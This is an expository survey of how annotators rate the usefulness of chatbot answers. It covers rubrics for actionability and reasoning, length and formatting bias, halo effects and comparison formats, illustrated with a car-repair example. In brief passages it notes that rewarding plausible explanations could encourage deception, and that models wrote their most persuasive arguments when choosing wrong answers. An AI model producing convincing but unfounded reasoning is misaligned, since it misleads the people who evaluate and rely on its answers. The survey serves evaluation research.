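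Nias and colleagues interpret the low agreement as a sign of real ambiguity in the responses, but caution that few reviewers rated the same items. The scale could also have contributed, because only its end points have descriptions. For actionability, these are "Not actionable" and "Highly actionable," so reviewers have to decide for themselves what "actionable" means. Ariel and Laban, by contrast, described every score and supplied worked examples.

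On the uncertainty question, a response that signals no uncertainty gets a 1, even if clear evidence justifies its confidence. It would be better to ask whether the response identifies the uncertainties that could affect the decision. For the car question, the main uncertainty is how long the repaired car will last. The price of gasoline is uncertain too, but it matters much less if the two cars use similar amounts.

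Neither instrument has a score for comparing options or for stating what would change the advice. A project could add both as yes-or-no items, in the style of RubricBench. For example, to pass "Does the answer compare the options on the same terms?", an answer would have to give both costs per month or both as totals. To pass "Does the answer identify a fact that would reverse its advice?", it would need a fact such as Answer B's break-even point of 19.2 months.

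### Actionable steps

An answer is actionable if the reader can tell from it what to do next. The simplest way to judge this is with a yes-or-no question. *SCRIBE* (Fawzi, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to answer students' questions about reports on their progress in online courses. A response counted as actionable if it had clear steps or instructions that the student could follow. Vague or generic advice did not count, but if the system could not find enough information, general advice counted as long as it was clear and not made up.

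Under the rule, a response automatically gets a "yes" if the question is purely informational, such as one about how grading works, and no action is relevant.

Two researchers applied the rule to 60 responses and agreed on every one, for a kappa of 1.0, compared with 0.76 for relevance and 0.84 for correctness. Actionability may be easier to judge because steps are visible on the page. But the sample was small, the researchers had agreed on the rubric together, and a yes-or-no question doesn't capture disagreements about degree. Perfect agreement would be much less likely among hundreds of contractors judging questions on any subject.

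Fawzi and colleagues also show that responses can become much more actionable without becoming measurably more correct, so a team can't judge accuracy by tracking actionability alone. They had GPT-4.1, instead of human judges, assess a model's responses to 192 questions before and after their training. The share of actionable responses rose from 70.8% to 84.9%, but the share of correct ones rose only from 81.8% to 82.8%, well within the margin of error.

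#### Explicit and concrete advice

Research on peer review offers a finer scale, because authors also need to know what to do with a reviewer's comments. *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (2025) lists four qualities that make a review comment useful to authors: being actionable, specific, verifiable and helpful. It includes 1,430 human-labeled comments. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) contains a five-point scale for actionability that combines two distinctions. An action is explicit if the comment states it and implicit if the reader has to infer it. It is concrete if the reader would know how to carry it out and vague if not. The table applies the scale to invented sentences about the car.

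| Score | Type of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Explicit and concrete | "Before you pay the $2,400, have a mechanic check the engine and transmission and estimate how many months the car has left." |
| 4 | Implicit but concrete | "A mechanic who checks the engine and transmission can usually estimate how many months a car has left." |
| 3 | Explicit but vague | "Look into the condition of your car." |
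| 2 | Implicit and vague | "The condition of the car matters here." |
| 1 | None | "Cars are a major expense for most households." |

At the border between 3 and 4, a concrete hint outranks a vague instruction. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) illustrates this with two review comments. A comment that other researchers compare their results with baselines X and Y earns a 4, because the authors can infer that they should do the same. "You should address the lack of technical novelty in this paper" earns a 3, because the authors have no obvious way to follow it. This order makes sense for researchers, who know what to do about a missing baseline, but it may not suit the general public. A driver who knows nothing about cars could read the 4 in the table as background information and never call a mechanic.

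Projects set different standards for a 5. *RbtAct* (2026), which also deals with review comments, requires a short plan with steps, their locations in the paper, parameters or tests, and the outcome that would resolve the issue. The best sentence in the table would not get a 5 by that standard, because it leaves out what to do with the mechanic's estimate. Adding "repair the car if the estimate is more than 19 months" would fix this and also improve the answer's decision support, so the two criteria overlap at the top of this scale.

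#### A checklist from health communication

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published in 2013, separately scores whether people can understand a text and whether they can identify what to do. The version for printed materials has seven items on actionability, including whether the text identifies at least one action, addresses the reader directly when describing actions, breaks actions into manageable steps, and gives simple instructions or examples for any calculations. Other items cover checklists, charts and visual aids.

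A reviewer marks each item "agree" (1 point), "disagree" (0 points) or, for some items, "not applicable." The score is the percentage of applicable items that earned a point:

actionability = 100 × (items marked "agree") / (items marked "agree" or "disagree")

If three of the seven items do not apply to a plain-text answer and the answer satisfies three of the other four, it scores 75%. It would score 43% if the reviewer marked the three irrelevant items "disagree." The tool fits chatbot answers reasonably well, since many resemble leaflets, but a short answer can be easy to act on without a checklist or a picture. None of the items covers whether the advice is correct.

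Software cannot yet make this judgment from the text alone. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (İlgen and Hattab, 2025) reviews six automatic measures that researchers use on simplified health texts, including word overlap and a formula based on word and sentence length. None of the six covers actionability, which is one of five qualities that İlgen and Hattab want people to help judge, along with clarity, trustworthiness, tone and cultural relevance.

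### Explained reasoning

An answer explains its reasoning if the reader can follow how it gets from the facts to its conclusion. The explanation doesn't have to describe what happened inside the model. A model may reach a recommendation in one way and justify it in another, and an annotator who sees only the text cannot tell whether this has happened.

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) presents a rubric for explanations and a dataset, CUBE, to test it on. The dataset has about 26,000 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions. Six language models wrote the great majority of them, and seven people wrote the rest. The questions covered common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and grading essays written by English learners.

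The rubric divides explanations into three types, each of which adds something to the one before:

- A **commentary** states the choice and gives a reason for it.
- A **justification** also provides evidence, from the question or from general knowledge.
- An **argument** also contains emotional appeals or qualifiers, such as "undeniably" or "presumably," that convey the writer's attitude.

Evaluators answer a series of yes-or-no questions. If the choice or the reason is missing, the text does not count as an explanation and the evaluation ends. If both are present, evaluators check six qualities: grammar, word choice, cohesion (the use of linking words), conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. An explanation that fails any of the six is a "bad commentary," and the evaluation ends. If it passes, evaluators check whether it has evidence and, if so, whether the evidence is plausible. For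 arguments, they then check whether the writer's stance is clear.

Two experts evaluated 920 explanations in this way, and GPT-4o evaluated those and another 4,140. The experts' agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.88 on the individual questions. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed their own agreement measure because standard ones do not suit a rubric with nested levels, so these figures are not comparable with kappa values.

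Bad explanations were uncommon. When models wrote them, the problem was nearly always a lack of conciseness (about 97% of cases for the open models and 99% for the closed ones), and rarely grammar, word choice or cohesion. Among human writers, contractors' bad explanations were mostly incoherent, while those by language-assessment professionals mostly had grammatical errors.

The rubric defines conciseness as the absence of redundant, irrelevant or excess sentences. An excess sentence is one the reader does not need in order to understand the answer. In one example, the correct option describes a woman who explains how to use a lawnmower and then cuts the grass. An explanation that repeats these events fails this criterion. The acceptable explanation is that the option "accurately reflects the sequence of events." This is shorter but does not name the events, so a reader has less to check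 it against.

The finding may not apply to advice. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator already has the question and options, so an explanation doesn't need to repeat them. In the answer about the car, repeating the user's $2,400 and 24 months shows where the $100 a month came from. Evaluators also check for redundancy before evidence, so they label an explanation with one redundant sentence a "bad commentary" without assessing its evidence, even if that evidence is excellent. If a project's main goal is advice that readers can verify, its evaluators should check the evidence first and treat repetition as a smaller fault.

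#### Checkable or merely convincing?

An explanation can sound right without giving the reader a way to check it. The Rubrik evaluators judge whether the evidence is plausible, meaning consistent with human reasoning and understanding. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues stress that their rubric does not test whether explanations are true. They also cite earlier research warning that rewarding plausible explanations could encourage deception, so they apply the criterion only to the evidence and not to the explanation as a whole.

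In their own results, answers with only a commentary tended to be wrong more often on three of the four tasks, so a richer explanation was a weak sign that the answer was correct. But on logical fallacies, the models tended to write arguments, the most persuasive type, when they had chosen the wrong answer. The researchers suspect that the task's design is partly responsible. Still, annotators cannot rely on a confident, elaborate explanation as evidence that the answer is correct.

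In Project Comprehension, reviewers scored actionability and grounding transparency separately. Nias and colleagues averaged each response's scores for plausibility, comprehension support and actionability into a measure of surface quality, which correlated moderately with grounding transparency (0.54). About 35 of the 240 responses (14.6%) had high surface quality but low grounding transparency. These responses gave readers a clear, sensible plan with little indication of what it was based on. The exact share is uncertain because agreement between reviewers was low.

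Annotators can measure this more directly by rating verifiability. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) includes a scale for review comments, where a 5 requires explicit, sufficient and robust evidence for the claim. Comments score lower when authors must make a significant effort to follow the justification. A similar question for general advice would be "Could the reader check the main claim using only the answer, its sources and what they already know?"

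In the car example, Answer B's $125 a month follows from the user's own figures, but Answer C gives no calculation for its $75. If Answer C had included "$9,000 over 120 months," its reasoning would have been just as wrong, but the user could have noticed that they had said 72 months, not 120. The advantage of a checkable explanation is that readers have a chance to find its errors. Annotators' ratings cannot show whether users take that chance or simply trust an answer more because it comes with an explanation.

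### When the criteria conflict

The table gives scores for the three answers about the car, again assuming the annotator has noticed Answer C's error. Decision support uses the goal fidelity score from Ariel and Laban's benchmark. Actionability is scored twice, once under SCRIBE's rule and once on the scale for review comments.

| Answer | Decision support (0 to 3) | Clear steps? | Actionability (1 to 5) | Can the reader check the reasoning? |
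|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general pros and cons, "it depends" | 1: lists factors but leaves the decision where it was | No: generic advice | 3: suggests asking a mechanic, but not about what | No: nothing connects the factors to this car |
| B: both monthly costs and the break-even point | 3: compares the options and shows what would change the advice | Yes | 5: get an inspection, then compare the result with 19.2 months | Yes: the costs follow from the user's figures |
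| C: steps for replacing the car, with a wrong cost | 2: recommends an option, but on a faulty comparison | Yes | 5: a list of steps in order | No: the $75 has no calculation or source |

Answers B and C rightly get the same marks for actionability, because both make it obvious what to do next. This is part of what makes Answer C dangerous, since a user could follow its steps and spend $9,000 for the wrong reason. A guideline that scores actionability therefore also needs to score correctness, and to give clear steps no credit in the overall rating if they result from a serious error. Without that rule, an annotator could rank Answer C above Answer A, even though Answer A would at least send the user to a mechanic.

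Answer A contains no reassurance, so the deletion test removes nothing and its displacement score is 0. The test detects padding with sympathy but misses Answer A's padding with general information. An annotator could extend the test by also deleting every sentence that would be equally true for any user with any car. This would remove almost all of Answer A but very little of Answer B.

Conflicts also arise when the user asks for the wrong thing. In another of Ariel and Laban's examples, someone who owes $12,000 on a credit card at 24% interest asks which cryptocurrencies to buy. One response names two coins and suggests starting with $500 to $1,000 while paying down the debt. Another names no coins, points out that the debt costs $2,880 a year in interest, and recommends paying it off first. Both responses give clear steps, but the researchers give the first 2 for goal fidelity and 1 for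 feasibility, and the second 3 on each criterion.

The scores are sensible but hard to reconcile with the written definition of goal fidelity, which tells raters to judge progress toward the specific thing the user asked for and not toward "a reframed goal." The better response does reframe the goal, from choosing coins to getting out of debt. The hard constraint, which the researchers identified when they wrote the scenario, justifies its score. Annotators who judge real conversations don't have constraints identified for them in advance, so they would need a rule for when an answer may depart from the request. The rule could allow this when the user's own message contains a fact that makes the request harmful or impossible. The debt would qualify, but an annotator's general dislike of cryptocurrency would not.

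Honesty about uncertainty can also make an answer harder to act on. An answer that lists everything that could go wrong can be harder to follow than one that leaves out the doubts, and it may leave the reader with no clear next step. Answer B avoids this by turning the main uncertainty into a threshold, so the user only needs to judge whether the repaired car is likely to last more than 19.2 months. Annotators can reward this if the guidelines distinguish between merely mentioning uncertainty and showing how it affects the choice.

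Ariel and Laban report their scores separately and advise against combining them, as do Nias and colleagues. A combined score would not show that Answer C is easy to act on but hard to check.

### When a criterion does not apply

A useful answer need not involve a decision, an action or reasoning. Someone who asks how a heat pump works may only want to understand it. If annotators have to score actionability anyway, they will either mark down a good explanation for lacking steps or invent a reason to give it a high score. Marking down such explanations could, over time, teach a model to end every explanation with unwanted advice.

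The instruments differ in how they score a criterion that does not apply. In Ariel and Laban's benchmark, feasibility is "not applicable" whenever the scenario has no hard constraint, as in the car question. If the user had added that they had only $3,000, feasibility would apply, and Answer C would score 0 for recommending a $9,000 purchase without mentioning that it exceeds the budget. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* averages actionability over only the applicable comments in a review and rounds up. SCRIBE automatically gives a "yes" when a response needs no steps, which has the drawback of grouping these responses with those that contain good steps.

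The effect can be large. Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which 30 are purely informational, and a model gives clear steps for 42 of the other 70. Under SCRIBE's rule, its actionability is 72% (30 + 42 out of 100). If the informational questions were marked "not applicable" instead, it would be 60% (42 out of 70). On a second test with 60 informational questions and the same success rate on the rest, SCRIBE's rule would give 84%, so the model would appear to have improved when only the mix of questions had changed.

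"Not applicable" should depend on the question and never on the answer. An answer to "Should I repair or replace my car?" that contains no steps has failed on actionability, and an annotator should not be able to excuse it by deciding that steps were unnecessary. The safest procedure is to decide which criteria apply before anyone reads an answer, just as RubricBench's annotators wrote their rubrics first. A guideline could include examples like these:

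| Request | Decision support | Actionable steps | Explained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I repair my car or replace it?" | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| "How do I reset my router?" | Not applicable | Applies | Applies only if a step needs a reason |
| "How does a heat pump work?" | Not applicable | Not applicable | Applies |
| "I don't want advice, I just need to vent." | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

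None of the three criteria applies to the last request, so annotators need another one, such as whether the reply shows an understanding of the person's situation. Requests can also be mixed. Someone whose husband has just left and who must cover next month's rent alone needs practical steps, and a little sympathy doesn't make those steps less useful. Ariel and Laban score a reply that contains both at 0 for displacement.

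Annotators also need a way to record that a criterion applies but they cannot judge it. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in evaluating AI-written reviews of scientific papers against human reviews. A human reviewer commented on an average of only 5 of 23 types of issue, so an AI comment with no human counterpart could be either wrong or something the reviewers had missed. The benchmark therefore skips any type of issue that no human reviewer of the paper raised. Similarly, if an annotator cannot tell whether a medical answer's reasoning is sound, marking it "not applicable" would wrongly suggest that the reasoning did not matter, and a middle score would look like a considered judgment. A separate "cannot judge" option lets the project send the answer to someone who can judge it.

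## Which qualities drive the overall rating, and how much does length count?

When annotators give an answer a single score or choose between answers, they weigh accuracy, completeness, clarity and other qualities, usually without a rule for how much each should count. Researchers try to estimate these weights either by collecting ratings of separate qualities and testing which best predict the overall judgment, or by asking annotators for written reasons and counting how often they mention each quality.

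### Working out the weights

The usual tool for the first method is linear regression, which treats the overall rating as a weighted sum:

predicted rating = constant + (weight 1 × quality 1) + (weight 2 × quality 2) + …

Software picks the weights that bring the predictions closest to the ratings annotators gave. For example, a weight of 0.7 for accuracy would mean that overall ratings tend to be 0.7 points higher when an answer scores one point higher on accuracy and the same on everything else.

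Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, applied this to 300 questions from the Explain Like I'm Five forum. Each question had four answers: the top-voted human answer, another human answer picked at random, and a formal and a casual one from ChatGPT. Three crowdworkers scored each of the 1,200 answers, with ten web pages at hand for checking facts. They scored factuality and overall acceptability from 0 to 3. For amount of information and formality, the ideal score was 0, with −1 for too little information or too casual a style and 1 for too much or too formal. The fitted formula, rearranged, is:

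acceptability = 3 − 2.048 × (3 − factuality) / 3 − 0.739 × |amount of information| − 0.335 × |formality|

The vertical bars mean that too much lowers the predicted rating as much as too little. (The printed equation swaps the labels for factuality and formality, but the scales make the intended version clear.) The predictions had a correlation of 0.853 with the annotators' ratings on the 20% of the data that the researchers held back for testing.

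The table applies the formula to the three answers about the car, with invented scores and an ideal level of formality throughout.

| Answer | Factuality | Amount of information | Predicted acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general pros and cons | 3 | −1 | 2.26 |
| B: both monthly costs and the break-even point | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |
| C, if the annotator thinks the $75 error is serious | 1 | 0 | 1.63 |
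| C, if the annotator thinks the error is minor | 2 | 0 | 2.32 |
| C, if the annotator misses the error | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |

The heavy weight on factuality applies to accuracy as annotators perceive it, so an error they miss does not lower the rating. An annotator who notices the error in Answer C but takes off only one point for it still rates Answer C slightly above Answer A.

Kamoda and colleagues conclude that factuality matters most, with nearly three times the weight of amount of information. That ratio compares a completely inaccurate answer with one that has the wrong amount of information. A single step down the factuality scale lowers the overall rating by 0.68 points, slightly less than the 0.74-point drop for too much or too little information. Readers therefore need to know the scales to interpret the weights.

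### Weights from 1.3 million comparisons

Results from a much larger dataset, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), are very different. It pools 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. Most of the comparisons come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange rather than from paid annotators. In these, an answer counts as preferred if it was posted later than another but ended up with a higher score. The rest come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots, and from an earlier research dataset that includes experts' choices.

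The researchers scored answers on nine qualities, using software and language models instead of people. They then fitted a logistic regression, the version of the method for choices between two options, to a sample of 5,074 comparisons:

log odds that A wins = sum of weight × (A's score − B's score)

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
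| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

If these weights apply directly to point differences, an answer that scores one point higher on coherence and is otherwise equal wins about 64% of the time. If it also scores one point lower on completeness, its win rate falls to about 55%.

This simple model picked the answer that people preferred in 68% of test cases. The best of three LLM judges (language models that choose between answers in place of a person) reached 69%, or 70% when given definitions of the nine qualities. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. A project that wants to predict choices like these therefore loses little accuracy by using nine visible weights instead of a language model whose reasons are hidden. Both approaches are still wrong almost a third of the time,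 compared with half the time for guessing, and some of those errors probably reflect noise in the votes.

Factuality has the largest weight in Kamoda and colleagues' study and almost none in Jahan and colleagues' study. Differences in measurement could explain much of the gap. Kamoda and colleagues compared annotators' overall ratings with the same annotators' opinions of factuality, while Jahan and colleagues compared forum votes with a software estimate of how many claims were true. If that estimate is rough, regression will understate factuality's weight. Many voters may also never have checked the facts.

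The negative weight on relevance means that, when the other eight scores were equal, the answer with the higher relevance score lost more often. It doesn't show that people dislike relevant answers. The researchers suggest that relevance barely varied within pairs, or that long-winded answers scored high on relevance but still lost. Overlap between the scores is another possible cause. Coherent, complete answers are usually relevant too, and when qualities rise and fall together, regression can give one too much weight and offset it with a negative weight on another.

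A bigger limitation for advice is that the researchers filtered out questions asking for personal advice or recommendations, which would have excluded the car question. The weights describe what people like in explanations, and the nine qualities don't include actionability.

Regression can weigh only the qualities that someone thought to measure. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) avoids this limit by having software propose the features. In its analysis of an earlier collection of forum votes, "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" had the highest weight (0.217), ahead of "is longer and more detailed" (0.170). None of the guidelines that OpenAI, Anthropic or NVIDIA published mentions surprise.

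### The reasons annotators write down

Wang and colleagues analyzed the written justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference. They took one from each of 6,618 tasks and had a language model decide which of the five HelpSteer attributes it discussed:

| Attribute | Share of justifications |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |

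They also checked the justifications for 24 other factors, in three groups, that earlier research had linked to preferences. In 90.1% of justifications, annotators mentioned at least one factor closely related to the attributes, such as how informative, well written or relevant an answer was. They mentioned style, such as how friendly, engaging or persuasive an answer was, in only 5.9%. They mentioned a flattery-like factor in 1.4%, and most of those mentions were about matching the user's writing style rather than agreeing with the user's views.

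The exact shares depend on the classifier. A simple search for related words found correctness in 12.9% of justifications and helpfulness in 11.0%, while the language model's figures were far higher and put helpfulness first. The 5.9% for style also excludes formatting, because the researchers counted "structured" as a word related to coherence, so the low figure is not evidence that headings and bold text had little influence.

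Wang and colleagues take the results as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. They may be right, but annotators who know the guidelines also know which reasons will look acceptable. Someone who preferred an answer because it was flattering has little incentive to say so, and may not have noticed the flattery.

The same guidelines show how hard it is to separate the reasons given for a rating from its causes. Under them, annotators should penalize unnecessary verbosity and, as in the 2025 version, prefer the shorter answer in a tie. But in the worked example of a "slightly better" answer, both answers about photosynthesis are correct, and the preferred one is longer and uses numbered stages and bullet points. The sample justification lists its style, formatting and additional facts, so a reader cannot tell whether the extra facts would have won without the bullet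 points.

Kamoda and colleagues compared annotators' justifications with the regression results from the same project. In the 50 longest justifications, annotators most often mentioned amount of information, factuality and formality, although formality had by far the smallest weight in the regression. The researchers suspect that annotators used these terms because the task had just asked them to rate those qualities.

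Some studies avoid relying on self-reports. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer the preferences behind people's choices, then condensed 4,469 of these preferences into 21 types. This keeps annotators' wish to look sensible from distorting the explanations, but the explanations are now a model's guesses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) instead recorded how annotators read. In one example, an annotator chose a reply to a question about flavoring beef patties that included a bizarre claim about mayonnaise as a weapon. The annotator's estimated gaze positions cluster on that phrase, but they don't establish whether it was the reason for the choice or a distraction. To find a cause, researchers have to change one feature of an answer and keep the rest the same.

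### Halo effects

Ratings of separate qualities may not be independent, because a rater's overall impression can influence the score for each one. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea of this halo effect to a 1920 paper by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have also found the effect in scoring with rubrics, where separate criteria are supposed to prevent it.

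A halo effect can make regression weights misleading. Suppose an annotator likes the tidy layout of Answer C, gives it 3 for acceptability, and then gives it 3 for factuality without checking the arithmetic. If this happens across many answers, the two scores will rise together, and the regression weight for factuality will partly reflect the effect of layout. Some of the 0.853 correlation in Kamoda and colleagues' data could have arisen this way, although their annotators had web pages to check claims against.

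An annotator's impression of a response can form before they read it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflect the users' expectations more than the models' performance. Language models show a similar bias when they are the raters. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), telling a model that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted its ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points.

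Project managers can limit the halo effect by hiding which model wrote an answer and by having one group of annotators check facts while another gives overall ratings. If one person must do both, checking the facts first helps keep the overall impression from influencing the factual score. A halo is hard to detect afterwards because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once.

### Longer answers usually win

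In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. Visitors to a conference and a website asked questions and voted between two anonymous answers. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Its win rate rose from 57% when the lengths were within 20% of each other to 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

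The preference for longer answers is not always so strong. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers were consistently but only slightly longer than rejected ones, and concludes that length alone cannot reliably identify which answer was chosen. In Kamoda and colleagues' study, the correlation between answer length and acceptability was just 0.22. The formal ChatGPT answers and the top-voted human answers had almost the same average length, but the ChatGPT answers scored 2.46 and the human answers 1.38.

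Longer answers might win because they contain more of what the reader needs, or because they look thorough to someone who has not read them closely. Weak models may also happen to write short answers. In RSI Arena, the lowest-rated chatbot had a median answer of 61 tokens. After more training, its median rose to 508 tokens and it did far better, but another chatbot cut its median from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed near the top.

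#### What statistical controls can separate

To remove the effect of weak models, researchers add features of the answers to the formula that ranks the models:

log odds that A wins = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + weight × (difference in length) + weight × (difference in bold text) + …

The calculation relies on a model's answers varying in length. If a model beats its rivals more often when its answer is longer than usual, the calculation attributes that advantage to length and whatever remains to the model's strength. Arena.ai, which runs a well-known public ranking of chatbots, has applied this kind of length control by default since May 2025.

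*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied this method to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare chatbots on their own questions. The results are percentage changes in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of a difference. The last column converts them to the chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

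| Feature | Change in odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Longer answer, among below-median-length answers | +44.6% | 59.1% |
| Longer answer, among above-median-length answers | +6.3% | 51.5% |

Extra length helped short answers much more than long ones. One possible reason is that short answers often leave out something the user needs, though a very short answer may also just look low-effort.

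Controlling for length changes a result more when the length effect is larger. Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. With the overall estimate of 8.3%, its expected share at equal length is still 58%. With the 44.6% estimate for short answers, it is only 51%.

The effect of formatting is even harder to isolate, because long answers also tend to contain more headings, lists and bold text. The combined effect of presentation is more certain than the effect of any one feature. In the French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text raised the odds by 27.0% when it was the only feature in the formula, by 19.0% when they included other formatting, and by 11.0% when they also included length and language. In RSI Arena, the weight for bold text fell from 0.22 in one round of voting to about zero in the next, while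 the weight for length more than doubled.

The effect of bold text also varied with the task. In an exploratory analysis of 2,618 French comparisons that a keyword search classified as requests for advice, bold text raised the odds by 38.9%, while headings and lists had no clear effect. Bold text may make the recommendation easier to find. Its effect was 15.8% in single-question conversations but 3.1% in those that had gone beyond one question before the vote. Users who keep talking may judge more by content, but they chose to continue, so they may also differ in other ways.

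None of these controls can show whether a longer answer won because of its content. If a chatbot adds a warning that the user needed, the answer gets longer and better at once, and the formula attributes the improvement to length. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for signs that controls remove only bias, which should bring the rankings closer to the results of capability tests. Instead, across 38 models, the ranking's correlation with a broad index of capabilities fell from 0.717 to 0.635 after controls for formatting, length and language. Capability tests do not measure usefulness either, but the result gives no reason to trust the adjusted ranking more than the raw one. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

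#### Changing the length on purpose

The most direct evidence about human annotators comes from an experiment with practicing lawyers. Yang and colleagues prompted a model to produce legal work of excellent, good and intermediate quality. The better version was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so lawyers who chose it could have been responding to its quality or its length.

The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 repeat comparisons. They kept each excellent document but generated a new version of the weaker one, so that it was now longer than the excellent one by about the same margin as it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version would have about 1,300. The lawyers chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%, so they now mostly chose the document that the model had written to a lower standard.

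A simple calculation splits the original preference into a part that goes with length (L) and a part that goes with everything else (Q), both in percentage points:

- Before the change: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- After the change: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage. This estimate is rough because there were so few lawyers, and the share due to everything else could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

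For the lawyers, which document was longer mattered more than how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, they chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, perhaps because they noticed only which document was longer. Visitors to RSI Arena chose the longer answer more often as the difference grew, but some of the answers there were only a sentence or two.

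Yang and colleagues do not call the whole 66% a bias, because the model had to write a new document to reach the longer target and may have added useful analysis. A cleaner test would add only repetition. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that expertise protects against length effects. Practicing lawyers had ranked the documents fairly well, but much of that success disappeared when length no longer indicated the better one.

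### When length is part of usefulness

Some questions need long answers, and some users ask for them. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate thorough explanations with evidence above brief, vague ones. If they value the evidence, a rating that ignores length completely would be less accurate.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) shows what users can lose when answers get shorter. The researchers tested models with and without a stored note that the user likes short answers, and counted how many decision-critical and optional items the answers kept.

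| Model | Median words, without and with the note | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |

All three models dropped some information the user needed for the decision, mostly because their answers were shorter. But DeepSeek's model cut its answers by 71% and its coverage of critical items fell by only 7 percentage points, so much of the original length was unnecessary. Annotators who always judge by length will therefore reward a lot of padding if they prefer longer answers and sometimes a dangerous omission if they prefer shorter ones.

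Length can also stand in for completeness. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), LLM judges scored answers against a list of criteria. For any one question, longer answers tended to score higher. But one family of models wrote answers more than twice as long as another's, and their average scores were almost identical, at 0.868 and 0.875. Answers that met more of the criteria were usually longer, but extra words alone did not raise the score. The human annotators in the other studies rarely had such a list to keep them focused on content.

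Efforts to remove length effects can therefore go too far. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two methods that weaken the link between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a better target for mathematics questions: extra words should make no difference between equally correct answers, and should never make a wrong answer rank above a right one. When rating advice, annotators could similarly ignore length unless the extra text would help the user decide, act or understand.

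Answer B could improve under this rule by getting longer. Its monthly costs leave out fuel and insurance, and one more sentence could explain that the replacement is the cheaper option if it saves more than $25 a month on those. An annotator should reward that sentence because it might change the user's decision. Answer A already has 600 words, and another 200 on the general pros and cons of car ownership should not raise its rating.

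## Should annotators score answers, compare them or check them against a list?

Once a project team has decided what counts as a useful answer, it has to choose how annotators record their judgments. The table shows the four main formats, with examples from the question about the $2,400 repair.

| Format | What an annotator might record | Main cost | What the record hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | Answer B gets 6 out of 7 | Annotators need a shared idea of what a 6 is | Why the answer got a 6 |
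| Pairwise comparison | Answer B is better than Answer A | The number of possible pairs grows quickly | Whether either answer is good enough to use |
| Rubric check | Answer C compares the two costs but gets the arithmetic wrong | Someone has to write a list for each question | Any quality missing from the list |
| Sentence-by-sentence marking | The sentence with the $75 is false and the others are fine | Each answer needs many judgments | What the answer leaves out, and whether its parts fit together |

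### The case for comparing

Psychologists have long argued that people are better at comparing two things than at giving one thing a score. Yang and colleagues trace the argument to a 1927 paper by L. L. Thurstone. One reason, according to Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, is that people interpret the points on a scale differently. Suppose a strict annotator gives Answer A a 3 and Answer B a 5, and a lenient one gives them a 5 and a 7. They disagree on both scores but agree that Answer B is better.

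Researchers can still turn comparisons into scores. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, finds the scores that best explain which answers won:

probability that A beats B = e^(A's score) / (e^(A's score) + e^(B's score))

An answer that scores one point above another should win 73% of comparisons between them, and one that scores two points above should win 88%. These scores are only relative. In the software Kinnear and colleagues used, they average about zero however good or bad the answers are overall.

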